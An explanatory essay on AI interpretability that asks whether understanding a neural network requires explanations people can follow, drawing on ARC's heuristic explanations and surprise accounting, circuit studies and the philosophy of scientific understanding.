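# Must understanding an AI system mean human understanding? Machine-checkable explanations and explanations people can follow

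## What it means to explain a neural network, and who the explanation is for

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain why trained neural networks behave as they do. Most researchers in the field want explanations that people can read. A smaller group wants explanations written in a formal language, so that a computer program can check and use them even if no person could understand them. Whether such an explanation would count as understanding the network depends partly on how "understanding" is defined, but the answer also affects what the field should try to build and how anyone could tell whether it had succeeded.

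### Programs that nobody wrote

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be a sentence in numerical form, and the output a score for every word that could come next. In between lie layers of small units, which researchers call neurons because nerve cells loosely inspired them. Each neuron takes the numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a fixed strength, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. For a neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ,

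a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where f might, for instance, replace every negative number with zero. The strengths w, together with the offset b, are the network's weights, and after training they stay the same whatever the input. The result a is the neuron's activation, which changes with every input. None of this arithmetic is hard. There is just a great deal of it: Llama 4 Maverick, a language model from Meta, has 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion come into play for each fragment of text, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

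An algorithm sets those values during training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the model makes mistakes, so that the model's performance improves. Developers need to design only the training process, as *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* (2025) notes. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) likewise acknowledges that the strategies the company's own models learn are hard to decipher.

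A developer can print out every weight and record every activation, but can't translate them into terms people understand. Gao and co-authors at OpenAI note that neurons activate in patterns that correspond to no concept people have, so researchers can't match neurons to concepts one by one, as they once hoped to. One hypothesis about the cause is superposition, which Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe as the idea that networks represent more features than they have neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread", so someone watching only neuron 1 couldn't tell "cat" from "chair".

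### What an explanation adds

Anyone can still test the model by sampling, which means running it on randomly drawn inputs and averaging the results. For a yes-or-no property, 10,000 runs estimate its frequency with a standard error of at most half a percentage point, however complicated the network is. But sampling doesn't explain the result. It is also nearly useless for very rare events, and it covers only the kinds of input the tester thought to draw from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap" between how systems perform in tests before release and how they behave in real use.

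Interpretability research tries to explain why a model produces the output it does. OpenAI's sparse-circuits work contains an unusually clear example. The researchers trained small language models in which most weights were zero, then cut one down to the part, called a circuit, that closes a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early layer in this circuit produces two signals, one for the presence of any quotation mark and one for single versus double. A later step skips the text in between and copies the opening mark's type to the end of the string, which determines the model's prediction. The circuit still did the task after the rest of the model was removed, and the model failed when the circuit's few connections were deleted. These tests help assess faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes.

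Someone who has read that account can answer questions it doesn't cover, such as what the model will write at the end of a string of nonsense words that began with a double quotation mark. The account is a followable explanation, meaning that a person with suitable training can read it, understand it and apply it to new cases. For years Anthropic's interpretability team pursued explanations of this kind for whole networks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team has since moved much of its effort to work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

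### Finding, checking, following, using

In the quotation-mark study, the same few people found the explanation, checked it against the model and followed it, and they would presumably have used it too if anything had needed repair. These are four separate jobs, which is easy to miss because one group usually does them all. Finding means searching for an account of the behaviour. Checking means testing whether the account is right. Following means that a person understands the account, and using means doing something with it, such as predicting a failure, fixing a fault or refusing to release a model.

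Mathematicians have recently had to separate the same tasks. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) divides solving a problem into successive steps: generating a proof, verifying it, communicating it clearly, and having other mathematicians digest it and work it into the standard theory. AI has sped up the first two steps far more than the rest, and Tao foresaw verified proofs of major results that no human understands well enough to explain. Some years earlier, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, divided up the task of explaining neural networks. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* lists three problems, none of which mentions a human reader: formally defining an explanation, finding one that is specific enough, and checking whether a given instance of the behaviour happens for the reason the explanation gives. ARC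 considered the second problem the main technical risk.

Ordinary software can already be improved using proofs that no person needs to follow. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") describes a project in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, turned existing tests for 123 open-source code libraries into precise statements of how the code should behave. Claude then wrote proofs that 239 entry points into those libraries would not crash under stated conditions, and a separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. When errors came to light, Claude corrected them and proved the new version. This leaves open whether the same arrangement would work for explanations of neural networks, which are much harder to specify precisely than a decompression routine.

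### Three conditions, each one in a million

ARC's *Competing with sampling* has an example that shows what is at stake. Suppose that a monitoring program examines everything a model produces and counts an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million. Suppose also that they are independent, meaning that the presence of one leaves the odds of the others unchanged. The probability of a catastrophe is then

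10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Someone who knows nothing of this structure can only run the model and count catastrophes. They would expect to see one in about 10¹⁸ runs, which would take some 32,000 years at a million runs a second. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the probability of each of the three conditions separately, using about a million runs for each, and multiply the results. At the same speed, this takes about three seconds.

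These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. A million runs will produce on average one hit per condition, which is too few for a good estimate. The relative error of a count of k hits is roughly 1/√k, so getting each rate to within 10% takes about 100 hits, or 100 million runs. Direct sampling also needs a hundred times more runs to reach that precision, so the ratio between the two methods' run counts stays the same.

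The estimate in this example depends almost entirely on the assumption that the three conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate, and measuring each condition separately would never reveal this. Justifying the assumption requires knowledge of how the model works and what inputs it receives.

No person needs to have that knowledge. The explanation could be a file that identifies the three conditions, points to the part of the computation that settles each, and records that they are independent. A program could take the file, measure the three rates and multiply them without anyone opening it. A person could also read a file with three conditions, but not one with forty thousand conditions and many tangled dependencies among them, though a suitable program could still do the arithmetic. ARC expects explanations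 of real networks to be more like the larger file, perhaps as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. In one version of its plan, ARC would even relax the checking and let the program that produces the estimate use an unverified explanation that another algorithm built up during training, provided that the estimates are accurate on average.

### What a machine check is worth

A machine-checkable explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a fixed algorithm, called the checker, can verify or score. "Checked by machine" can mean at least three things, which differ greatly in usefulness.

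A formal proof gives the strongest guarantee of any machine-checkable explanation. Every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a program can check it without understanding the subject. In Lean, a language for writing such proofs, a small program called the kernel does the checking. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written the kernel in several different languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. If the axioms and the checker are sound, a proof that passes shows that its statement holds for every input it covers, including inputs that nobody will ever test.

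That statement is the specification, for example "accuracy on these inputs is at least 95%", and the guarantee covers nothing beyond it. Someone has to write the specification before any proof can start, as Metz explains in *Cyber Defence*, and verified software can still surprise its designers because they cannot anticipate everything its users will do. A checker also does not establish that the formal statement describes the real system. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and academic and industry partners, produces a cryptographic certificate that a particular language model generated a particular reply, and its makers used Lean to prove the scheme sound. The scheme exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and running code. Help Net Security reports that the team does not promise that the three agree, and someone has to go through the Lean statements by hand to find out. The specification,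 the axioms, the checker and the match to the real system make up the trusted base, which people must accept or examine for themselves before they can rely on the checker's result. Even then a proof may explain very little, since a checker will accept one that simply tries every possible input.

For large networks a proof may also be unobtainable. To prove the figure of 10⁻¹⁸ in the example above, one would have to rule out every unforeseen link among the three conditions. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from 2024, suggests assuming instead that there is no such link until someone points one out, much as one might guess without proof that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros. The result is an estimate, and ARC scores the explanation behind it by adding up, in bits, what the explanation had to assume and what it leaves unexplained. Anyone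 who applies this rule will get the same score, so it can be used to compare rival explanations. The score does not limit the error, however. The estimate is a best guess from the structure found so far, and one overlooked link can overturn it. It still differs from an estimate made by sampling, which assumes that unseen behaviour looks like behaviour already seen. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC concedes that it has no clear definition of the "mechanistic" estimates it wants, but its rule of thumb is that they never make this assumption.

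An explanation can also be ordinary prose, with another AI as the judge. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a system built from three copies of a language model. The first is the model under study. The second writes a passage of text about the first copy's activations, and the third tries to rebuild those activations from the text alone. The closer the reconstruction, the better the score. A high score guarantees that this particular third copy can recover the activations from the text, but not that the text is true. Anthropic found passages that invented details, including a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the model's input. An invented phrase is easy to catch by checking the input, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. The company's researchers look for recurring themes and seek confirmation by other methods.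 This kind of explanation is the easiest for a person to read but has the weakest check, and the judge is itself a network that nobody fully understands.

### Two answers

One answer is that people don't need to be able to follow the explanation. ARC explicitly seeks a full, algorithmic understanding of models rather than the partial, human understanding that almost everyone else in the field pursues. On this view, people want to understand a model so that they can predict what it will do, especially in situations too rare to show up in tests, and act on the prediction. If a program can use the explanation to do that, the explanation has served its purpose. Requiring that people also understand it would limit research to the parts of a network that happen to be simple. Even some researchers who define their subject by its human audience partly sympathize with this view. Bereska and Gavves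 describe mechanistic interpretability as the recovery of "human-understandable algorithms and concepts", but they also want to define a network's features without reference to human concepts, because more capable models may come to rely on features that people do not share.

The other answer is that an explanation nobody follows is useful but does not yet amount to understanding. Tao quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who measured success in mathematics by whether the work helps people understand and think more clearly. By that standard, a correct proof that no one can take in is unfinished. Human understanding also matters for practical reasons when the explanation is of a neural network. People choose the specification, and someone who cannot follow the explanation will struggle to notice that the specification omits something important. A checker cannot catch that omission, because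 it only tests the explanation against the specification it is given. And if an estimate comes back too high, someone has to decide what to do about the model and defend that decision to others, which is hard to do without knowing the reasons behind the number.

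## Philosophical arguments about whether understanding needs a person

This disagreement is partly about words. Many researchers define interpretability as requiring a human reader, which rules out any explanation that no person can follow, however useful it is. A few don't specify who the reader must be, so whether such an explanation qualifies depends largely on what they count as a reader.

### Who the audience is

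*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) defines a model as interpretable for a stakeholder if and only if that stakeholder can understand it well enough. The stakeholders are the developers, whoever deploys the system and, most importantly, the people its decisions affect. A network can therefore be interpretable for its developer but opaque to a loan applicant, and an explanation that only a program can use does not make the network interpretable for any stakeholder.

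Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, define an explanation of a model as a representation of it in a particular language, for a particular audience and purpose. A model is explainable if some such representation is accurate, uses language the audience understands and achieves its purpose. This definition alone would let a proof checker be the audience, but Merry and colleagues also require part of every explanation to be "human-comprehensible". That part is the hypothesis about what some part of the model does. The other part, the evidence for the hypothesis, doesn't have to be comprehensible to humans and can be a derivation or an algorithmic check, as long as the intended audience accepts evidence of that kind. They compare this to medicine, where a patient can understand the claim that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by keeping the heart rate down,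 and leave the clinical trials to a pharmacologist.

For networks, this arrangement allows a short claim backed by a million-line machine-checked proof, but not a claim that is itself a million lines long. A complete explanation also needs a readable hypothesis for every part of the model and for every way the parts combine, so a readable summary such as "accuracy is at least 95%" isn't enough. For example, someone who knows that one part computes a risk from age and another computes a risk from blood pressure still doesn't know whether the model adds or multiplies the two risks.

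In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) go further and make the audience a variable in the mathematics. Interpretability in their theory is always relative to a "target entity", which may be an expert, a group of people, an idealised user or another AI. They work the theory out for a "bounded formal user", who has a fixed vocabulary of concepts, a way of judging how far each concept applies to an object, and limited computing power. A model is interpretable for such a user if it uses the concepts as the user does, if its output depends only on those concepts, and if it combines them in ways the user can work through. Barbiero and colleagues point out that a rule with a thousand clauses joined by "and" is well defined, but no person can meaningfully process it. The rule is then interpretable for a program but not for a person, and the theory does not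 rank either verdict above the other.

Opening the audience to machines has a cost, which is easiest to see in an earlier definition by some of the same researchers. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, call a function m interpretable for a user if the user's own reasoning h always reaches the same result. With τ for the translation between the model's terms and the user's, the condition is

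τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

A model is interpretable to a user if translating the model's answer gives the same result as translating the input and having the user work out the answer. The researchers conclude that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable user and translation. Confirming this input by input can be impractical, since even an image of 100 black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If the user is a second copy of the network and the translation changes nothing, the two agree on every input, so the network is perfectly interpretable to its copy even though nobody has learned anything. A definition that admits machine audiences therefore needs a limit on which machines qualify, and someone has to choose it.

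### A billion lines

The main philosophical accounts of understanding differ on the following case. Suppose a network has a billion weights, and a file of a billion lines formally explains its performance by deducing from the weights that it correctly classifies at least 95% of a specified set of inputs. The file traces how the network's parts combine to produce this result, through an enormous number of special cases, rather than just running the inputs one at a time. Every line is correct, and a checker has accepted the whole file. A person reading one line a second, without sleep, would need almost 32 years to finish it and would by then have forgotten nearly all of it.

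Carl Hempel, who shaped much of the modern debate about scientific explanation, would readily have called the file an explanation. For Hempel, to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and particular facts, all of them true. On his view, as Páez describes it in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, any understanding that results is a psychological by-product and falls outside the philosophical theory, so an explanation can exist without anyone understanding it. Hempel's model covers particular events, and the 95% figure is a general claim about the network, but a similar file could deduce why the network gave one particular image one particular label.

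In a 2021 article, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher apply this view to neural networks, arguing that complexity never stops something from being an explanation. One can explain why a network put an image in a certain class by listing every weight, the architecture and the input values, and deducing the output, even if the list is unmanageable.

Páez makes two objections to this in *Axe the X in XAI*. The first is that a list of weights is a finite list of particular facts, and Hempel himself denied that any such list counts as a law. This seems right about a bare list, but it has less force against the billion-line file, which would have to contain general statements about all inputs of a given kind. The second objection is that nobody can verify the weights in a network's hidden layers, because many different settings would give equally accurate models. Páez seems to conflate two problems here.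 The training data may not determine which weights a network ends up with, but anyone who has the trained network can read them.

Henk de Regt's account of understanding centres on the user of the explanation. In *Scientific understanding*, de Regt (2015) argues that understanding a phenomenon consists in being able to use a theory to predict how the system will behave, and that the crucial condition is that the theory be intelligible, not that it be true. In the book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, de Regt proposes that a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. What counts as intelligible therefore varies with the scientists' skills and the period, as de Regt and Dieks (2003) also argue in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*. In the seventeenth century,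 most physicists found a mechanics intelligible only if bodies acted on each other by contact, but after Newton's success, action at a distance became the model of intelligibility.

The billion-line file fails this test badly. No one can look it over and say roughly what would follow if the inputs were noisier or the network had one less layer. The checker can confirm that the deduction is correct, but that doesn't help anyone make such estimates. A program working through the lines doesn't pass either, because it only performs exact calculations. On de Regt's account, then, nobody understands the network yet, though later scientists with better notation might find a way to read such files.

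Machines qualify more easily under accounts that equate understanding with abilities. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, whom Páez follows, hold that understanding something means being able to tell what would have happened if things had been different and how to bring about a desired change. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, sort the abilities into six clusters: recognising, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. They have people in mind, because they want a concept that can be measured in user studies. But they also cite a 2016 test by Thórisson and colleagues, meant for any potentially intelligent agent, of whether the agent can predict a phenomenon, achieve goals with it, explain it and re-create it. Ylikoski adds that an ability can rest on any inner basis, provided that the performance is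 correct, which leaves no obvious reason to exclude a program.

The checker has almost none of these abilities, since it only accepts or rejects. A different program might use the file to work out how accuracy would fall if someone deleted a group of weights, or which weights to change to raise it. That program would understand the network to some degree, and more so if it could also explain the result to another agent. Prediction alone is too easy a test of understanding. The copy of the network from the earlier example predicts the original's outputs perfectly just by running, but it offers only trial and error for finding the change that would produce a wanted behaviour.

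Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defines two terms that describe people's difficulty with such a file. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent doesn't then know every element of the process that bears on justifying its result. It is essentially opaque if the agent's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, whose steps are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. Both definitions are about agents in general, so the billion-line file can be essentially opaque to every person and still transparent to some machine.

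Even a reader with unlimited patience might gain little understanding from the billion-line file. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water and produced a mountain of tape. All the facts would be on the tape, but it isn't clear how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in them. The file could likewise be complete and correct but contain no concept that would help a reader understand its steps as a whole.

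### The case for a human reader

Páez argues that the point of explaining a model is to make it understandable to the people with a stake in it. Without some account of what it is for a person to understand a model, researchers have no well-defined goal and no way of telling whether a method has worked. Engineers who ignore this tend to build explanations that suit themselves and not the doctor or parole officer who will use the system. Fleisher adds a moral consideration. People who lose a loan, a job or their freedom through an automated decision deserve to know the reasons, and if they can't understand the reasons they haven't really received them. (Whether the law agrees is a separate question.)

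Such a requirement would be pointless if people couldn't meet it. Fleisher responds that a person understands why something happened if they accept an explanation and can use its information about patterns of cause and effect, even if the explanation is partly false. Students who learn Newtonian mechanics, for example, gain real understanding of why things fall, although general relativity is more accurate. Scientists deliberately use idealised models that misrepresent their subject, because the simplification shows which factors matter.

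Fleisher thinks that simple models of complicated networks can work in the same way. The main example is LIME, a method that takes one decision, makes many altered versions of the input, records how the network classifies each one, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula works nothing like the network, and it is accurate only for inputs close to the original. But when researchers applied LIME to a classifier that told wolves from huskies, it showed that the classifier was relying on snow in the background. Someone who knows this can predict that the classifier will fail on a husky in the snow, which they might not have been able to do from a complete and correct file of a billion lines.

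This is probably the best reason to want explanations people can follow, but it is weaker as an argument that understanding *requires* them. Fleisher offers the account only as a sufficient condition for understanding and explicitly allows that there may be other routes to it. Páez shows that researchers who aim at human understanding should study it, which leaves open whether they should always have that aim. ARC's goal of estimating the probability of a catastrophic output is well defined without reference to what people understand.

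Idealisation also has a limit that matters for safety. Páez quotes the philosopher Catherine Elgin, for whom a model can be "true enough" when it diverges from the truth only in cases nobody cares about. The husky example fits because the snow affected ordinary pictures, so a rough account was enough to expose it. But a simplified model leaves out rare exceptions, which makes it unsuitable when the failure we need to explain happens once in a billion inputs. A program can use an explanation that keeps every exception, even if people can't read it. People still have to decide which cases the specification should cover. For that they need to understand what is at stake, but they may not need to understand the network.

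### What the owner of a checker knows

Suppose an engineer runs the checker on the billion-line file. She has read the checker's source code, which is short, and has good reason to trust it. The checker accepts the file, and she now believes the network meets its specification.

The engineer's belief is justified. Philosophers distinguish between justification by reasons the believer can state and justification by the reliability of the process that produced the belief. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) points out that people constantly depend on the second kind. They trust their eyes without knowing how the visual system works, and they trust experts whose accounts of their own reasoning are often reconstructed after the fact. The engineer has a stronger justification than these people do, because she understands why the checker is reliable and doesn't have to rely on its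 track record alone.

However, she understands only the checker. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) contrasts believing an oracle for reasons external to its message, such as past successes, with believing something because of what an explanation contains. The engineer's reasons are excellent, but none come from the content of the file. In a similar example from Páez, someone who has heard many times that greenhouse gases are warming the planet knows why it is warming but doesn't understand why, because they can't say what a massive volcanic eruption would do to the temperature. The engineer may be worse off, since she can't even name a cause. If a colleague asks whether the accuracy would hold up on darker photographs, she can't answer until someone produces another file for her to check.

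The case is harder if she has a machine that produces those further files on demand. She types in a question about darker photographs or about deleting a layer, and a minute later the machine gives her a correct answer deduced from the weights. She can now pass most tests that an ability theorist would set. If only correct performance matters, as Ylikoski remarks, she seems to understand.

Páez would object that adjusting a model and watching its output gives a person only weak generalisations, and that real "what if" reasoning has to come from knowledge of how the model works. This objection is weaker here because the machine's answers do come from how the model works, even though the engineer doesn't have that knowledge herself. She seems to have access to a great many truths about the network, each on request, but she can't tell which request to make. A person who understood that the classifier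 relied on snow would think at once of huskies in winter, whereas the engineer would have to hit on that question by luck or ask thousands of others first. If the machine also chose the questions, she would add very little, and whatever understanding there was would belong mostly to the machine.

### Groups and partnerships

Perhaps understanding can belong to a group rather than to one person. Scientists have long divided up work that none of them could master alone. Humphreys accepts this but thinks most simulations are opaque in a different way, because even a whole group can't follow the computation.

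A thousand people could read the billion-line file in under twelve days if each read a million lines, one per second, without stopping. Each could vouch for their own portion, and together they would have checked the entire deduction, though more slowly and with more mistakes than the checker. It would be odd to say that the group understood the network, because nobody would have put the pieces together. Several of the philosophers whom Páez cites regard this as the difference between understanding something and knowing many separate facts about it.

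Merry and colleagues describe a structure that would do better, a tree of explanations with the smallest parts of the model at the bottom and, at every junction above, a readable statement of how the pieces below it combine. If each junction joined ten pieces, nine levels of junctions would cover a billion parts. Different people could master different branches, and the person at the top would need to know only how the last ten pieces fit together and whom to ask about the rest. Large engineering firms understand aircraft in roughly this way, and there seems to be no good reason to deny that such a group understands.

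A person and a machine could share the tree in the same way, with the machine storing it, checking each junction and fetching whichever branch the person wanted to see. But the tree exists only if the network breaks down into parts that short statements can describe, and the same is true at every level above. If so, there was always an explanation people could follow, and the billion-line file was just a clumsy way of writing it. Otherwise, dividing the work won't help, because the person would have nothing readable to look at.

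### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Whether networks can be broken down this way is an open question, and the answer depends on what people can understand as well as on the networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the question in terms of concepts. A machine may use concepts that people don't understand. This isn't necessarily a problem, because people can often learn such concepts with effort or a good translation. But there might be some that people can't learn by any means, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts. If a network's behaviour depends heavily on alien concepts, no tree of readable statements will capture it.

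Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that this happens little or not at all. It concerns networks that generalise, meaning those that have learned regularities they can apply to new data rather than memorising their training examples. In its strong form, everything important for the behaviour of such a system is human-understandable, provided the system belongs to a certain "explanatory complexity class". In its weak form, most of the important behaviour is. They model the idea on computational universality, the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, and suggest that minds above some threshold may likewise all be able to understand one another. They don't argue that the principle is true, and they leave defining the complexity class to later work.

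They do argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed without it. The researchers are people, and it is hard to see how they could make progress if they can't understand most of the concepts that drive a model. Refuting even the weak form would give these researchers reason to work on something else.

How far this follows depends on how the field is defined. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves list four conditions for an explanation to count as mechanistic. It must concern the model rather than the larger system around it, refer to real things, trace causes step by step, and be falsifiable. None of these conditions mentions people, and the billion-line file could meet them all. So programs could presumably still find, test and use mechanistic explanations of a network full of alien concepts. Only the project of putting those explanations into human terms would fail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi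 would reply that an explanation is more than a correct account. They observe that a zip file compresses its contents, but it isn't obvious that anyone understands the contents better for having it. In the preprint of the same paper, they write that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's existing concepts and goals, and the interpreters they care about are people.

The principle may also be true but of little practical use. The analogy with universal computers holds only if one ignores time and memory. An old pocket calculator with enough paper tape could in theory simulate a data centre, but the simulation would take longer than a human lifetime. The strong form of the principle similarly assumes that people have enough time, memory devices and cognitive tools. Humphreys warned that computational science means philosophers must ask what is possible in practice, and by that measure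 an explanation that takes 32 years to read isn't available to people who must decide this month whether to release a model. The help from tools also needs a limit, because if tools may do all the reasoning, the principle is true of everything and we learn nothing from it about human understanding.

The weak form is less reassuring about safety than it seems. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that one might measure "most" of a network's behaviour by the share of variance explained, which gives common behaviour more weight than rare behaviour. By that measure, someone could understand 99.9% of what a network does and still not know about the one input in a billion that makes it do something disastrous.

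## Formal definitions of explanation that need no human reader

ARC's research begins with that one disastrous input in a billion. ARC describes a simple scheme for training such disasters out of a model. Developers build a catastrophe detector, a slow and careful program that takes the model's output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. They then search for the kinds of input most likely to trigger the detector, while adjusting the model to trigger it less often. Both parts of the scheme require the probability of a catastrophic output on a given range of inputs. Sampling can't provide a useful estimate when catastrophes are very rare, so the developers couldn't tell whether their last adjustment made the model safer.

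ARC wants an algorithm to deduce the number from a formal explanation of the model's structure, even if that explanation is as long and incomprehensible as the model itself. In an earlier essay, ARC calls this a relatively unambitious goal for interpretability, because finding an explanation people can understand is likely to be much harder than finding any explanation at all.

### Why ARC gave up on proofs

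ARC thinks proofs, the obvious choice for formal explanations, are unworkable for large networks, although it supported other researchers' work on proofs about a very small one. A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network might affect one another, including ways that make no difference in practice. It must assume the worst case for each, and these assumptions add up until the guarantee is nearly worthless.

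In ARC's example, from a network that recognises images, one neuron that responds to curves feeds a later neuron that also responds to curves. Anyone who looks at the weights between them will conclude that the first helps activate the second. Proving this would also require ruling out a third neuron that cancels the first one's signal. Researchers who study such networks assume there is no such neuron unless someone finds one.

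Mathematicians and physicists know how hard it is to prove that something has no structure. A gas spreads through a room because nothing organises its molecules to do otherwise, but ARC notes that proving this seems out of reach, even in a formal model of the gas.

Hence ARC's rule of assuming no link until someone points one out, which it calls the presumption of independence. *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, an essay by a former ARC intern, contains a small example from arithmetic. A quarter of all whole numbers are divisible by 4, and a sixth are divisible by 6. If the two properties were unrelated, the share of numbers with both would be

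1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24.

The true share is 1/12. The presumption fails here because any number divisible by 4 or 6 must be even. Accounting for this one fact corrects the estimate. Half of all numbers are even, and among those, half are divisible by 4 and, independently, a third are divisible by 6, so the share divisible by both is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12.

ARC calls an estimate of this kind a heuristic explanation. Confidence in it comes from having searched thoroughly for structure.

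### Scoring an explanation in bits

ARC calls its method of scoring explanations surprise accounting, because the bits measure surprise. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin toss. The score is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The surprise of the explanation is the number of things in it that "just worked out" for no apparent reason. The surprise given the explanation is how unlikely the behaviour still is once one knows those things.

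ARC works through an example circuit made of logic gates. An AND gate outputs TRUE only if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate turns TRUE into FALSE and FALSE into TRUE. The circuit has two halves, and each passes the same eight inputs through a tree of seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates scattered along the connections, to produce one result. A final gate combines the two results. The arrangement looks random, but the circuit seems to output TRUE whatever the inputs are.

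Eight inputs have 2⁸ = 256 possible settings, and without an explanation each output could as easily have been FALSE. The behaviour is then as surprising as 256 correct calls in a row:

0 + 256 = 256 bits.

The simplest thing to notice is that the final gate is an OR. This costs 1 bit, since it might equally have been an AND. Three of the four possible pairs of inputs make an OR gate output TRUE, so each TRUE now has a probability of 0.75 and the total falls to

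1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 107.25 bits.

One gate has accounted for more than half of the surprise, although it proves nothing, since an OR gate can still output FALSE.

The NOT gates follow a pattern too. Every connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. At the eight pairs where the inputs enter, exactly one connection of each pair has a NOT gate. At the other seven pairs, either both have one or neither does. The two halves therefore start out with opposite values. If two matching gates are of different kinds, one AND and one OR, their outputs are still opposite. If they are of the same kind, the opposition on average disappears. Someone who hasn't yet compared the gates has to treat the two cases as equally likely, so the correlation between the halves shrinks by half at each of the three layers, from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125. Inputs that tend to disagree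 are less likely to both be FALSE, which raises the final gate's chance of outputting TRUE to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. The 15 pairs cost 15 bits on top of the 1 bit for the final gate:

16 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 107.17 bits.

That is an improvement of less than a tenth of a bit.

The last pattern is in the AND and OR gates themselves. Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and the reverse. Noticing this costs 7 bits for the seven pairs. Matching gates are now always of different kinds, so the opposition survives every layer, and the bottom half always produces the opposite of the top half. (Logicians know this as De Morgan's laws: "not both A and B" means the same as "not A, or not B".) The final OR gate always has exactly one TRUE input and can't output FALSE:

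23 + 0 = 23 bits.

The pattern of NOT gates was nearly worthless alone, but the full explanation needs it. This could matter in practice because ARC hopes computers will find explanations through many small adjustments, each of which lowers the total surprise. A search that kept only clear improvements might discard the pattern and never get the total below 107. The example also doesn't show how an algorithm would notice such patterns, since its author built the circuit around them.

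### When there is nothing left to understand

The author can tell whether a better explanation exists because he built the circuit. He chose the gates of the top half at random, made the bottom half by copying and negating the top, and joined the two with an OR. Unless another pattern arose by chance, there is nothing more to find. ARC generalises from this case, arguing that if an explanation's total surprise equals the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour, there is no reason to expect a better one. For a trained network, most of the selection comes from training.

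By this measure, full understanding means having an explanation whose total nobody could lower. Part of that total may still be due to chance. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that the best anyone can do is treat the output as random, and someone who does so has missed nothing useful.

The same standard determines when a lookup table is good enough. Suppose a network correctly says which of 1,000 numbers are on a list. If the list contains the even numbers, a description of how the network tests for evenness will score far better than a table of 1,000 entries. If the list was chosen at random and the network memorised it, no explanation is likely to do much better than the table. In that case the table misses no underlying rule, though many people would hesitate to call it understanding.

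The score does not account for how long a person would need to take in the explanation. This makes no difference in the circuit example, because the explanation with the lowest total is also the one a person would find most satisfying. But an explanation of a large network might run to hundreds of billions of bits and still have the lowest total. A person would not find that explanation the most satisfying, and ARC's definition would not count this against it.

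People do have to choose the baseline. The 1 bit for the final gate assumes that AND and OR were equally likely, which is reasonable for a circuit built by coin tosses. It is much less clear what a "random" language model would look like, and researchers who chose different baselines would get different totals.

### The matching sampling principle

Surprise accounting can rank explanations, but the best explanation of a network might still be useless for predicting what the network does. In 2025 ARC adopted a more practical standard: an estimate based on an explanation should be at least as accurate as one made by sampling for the same computing time. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that this is always possible, given a suitable explanation. The summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* presents the principle as a potential formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

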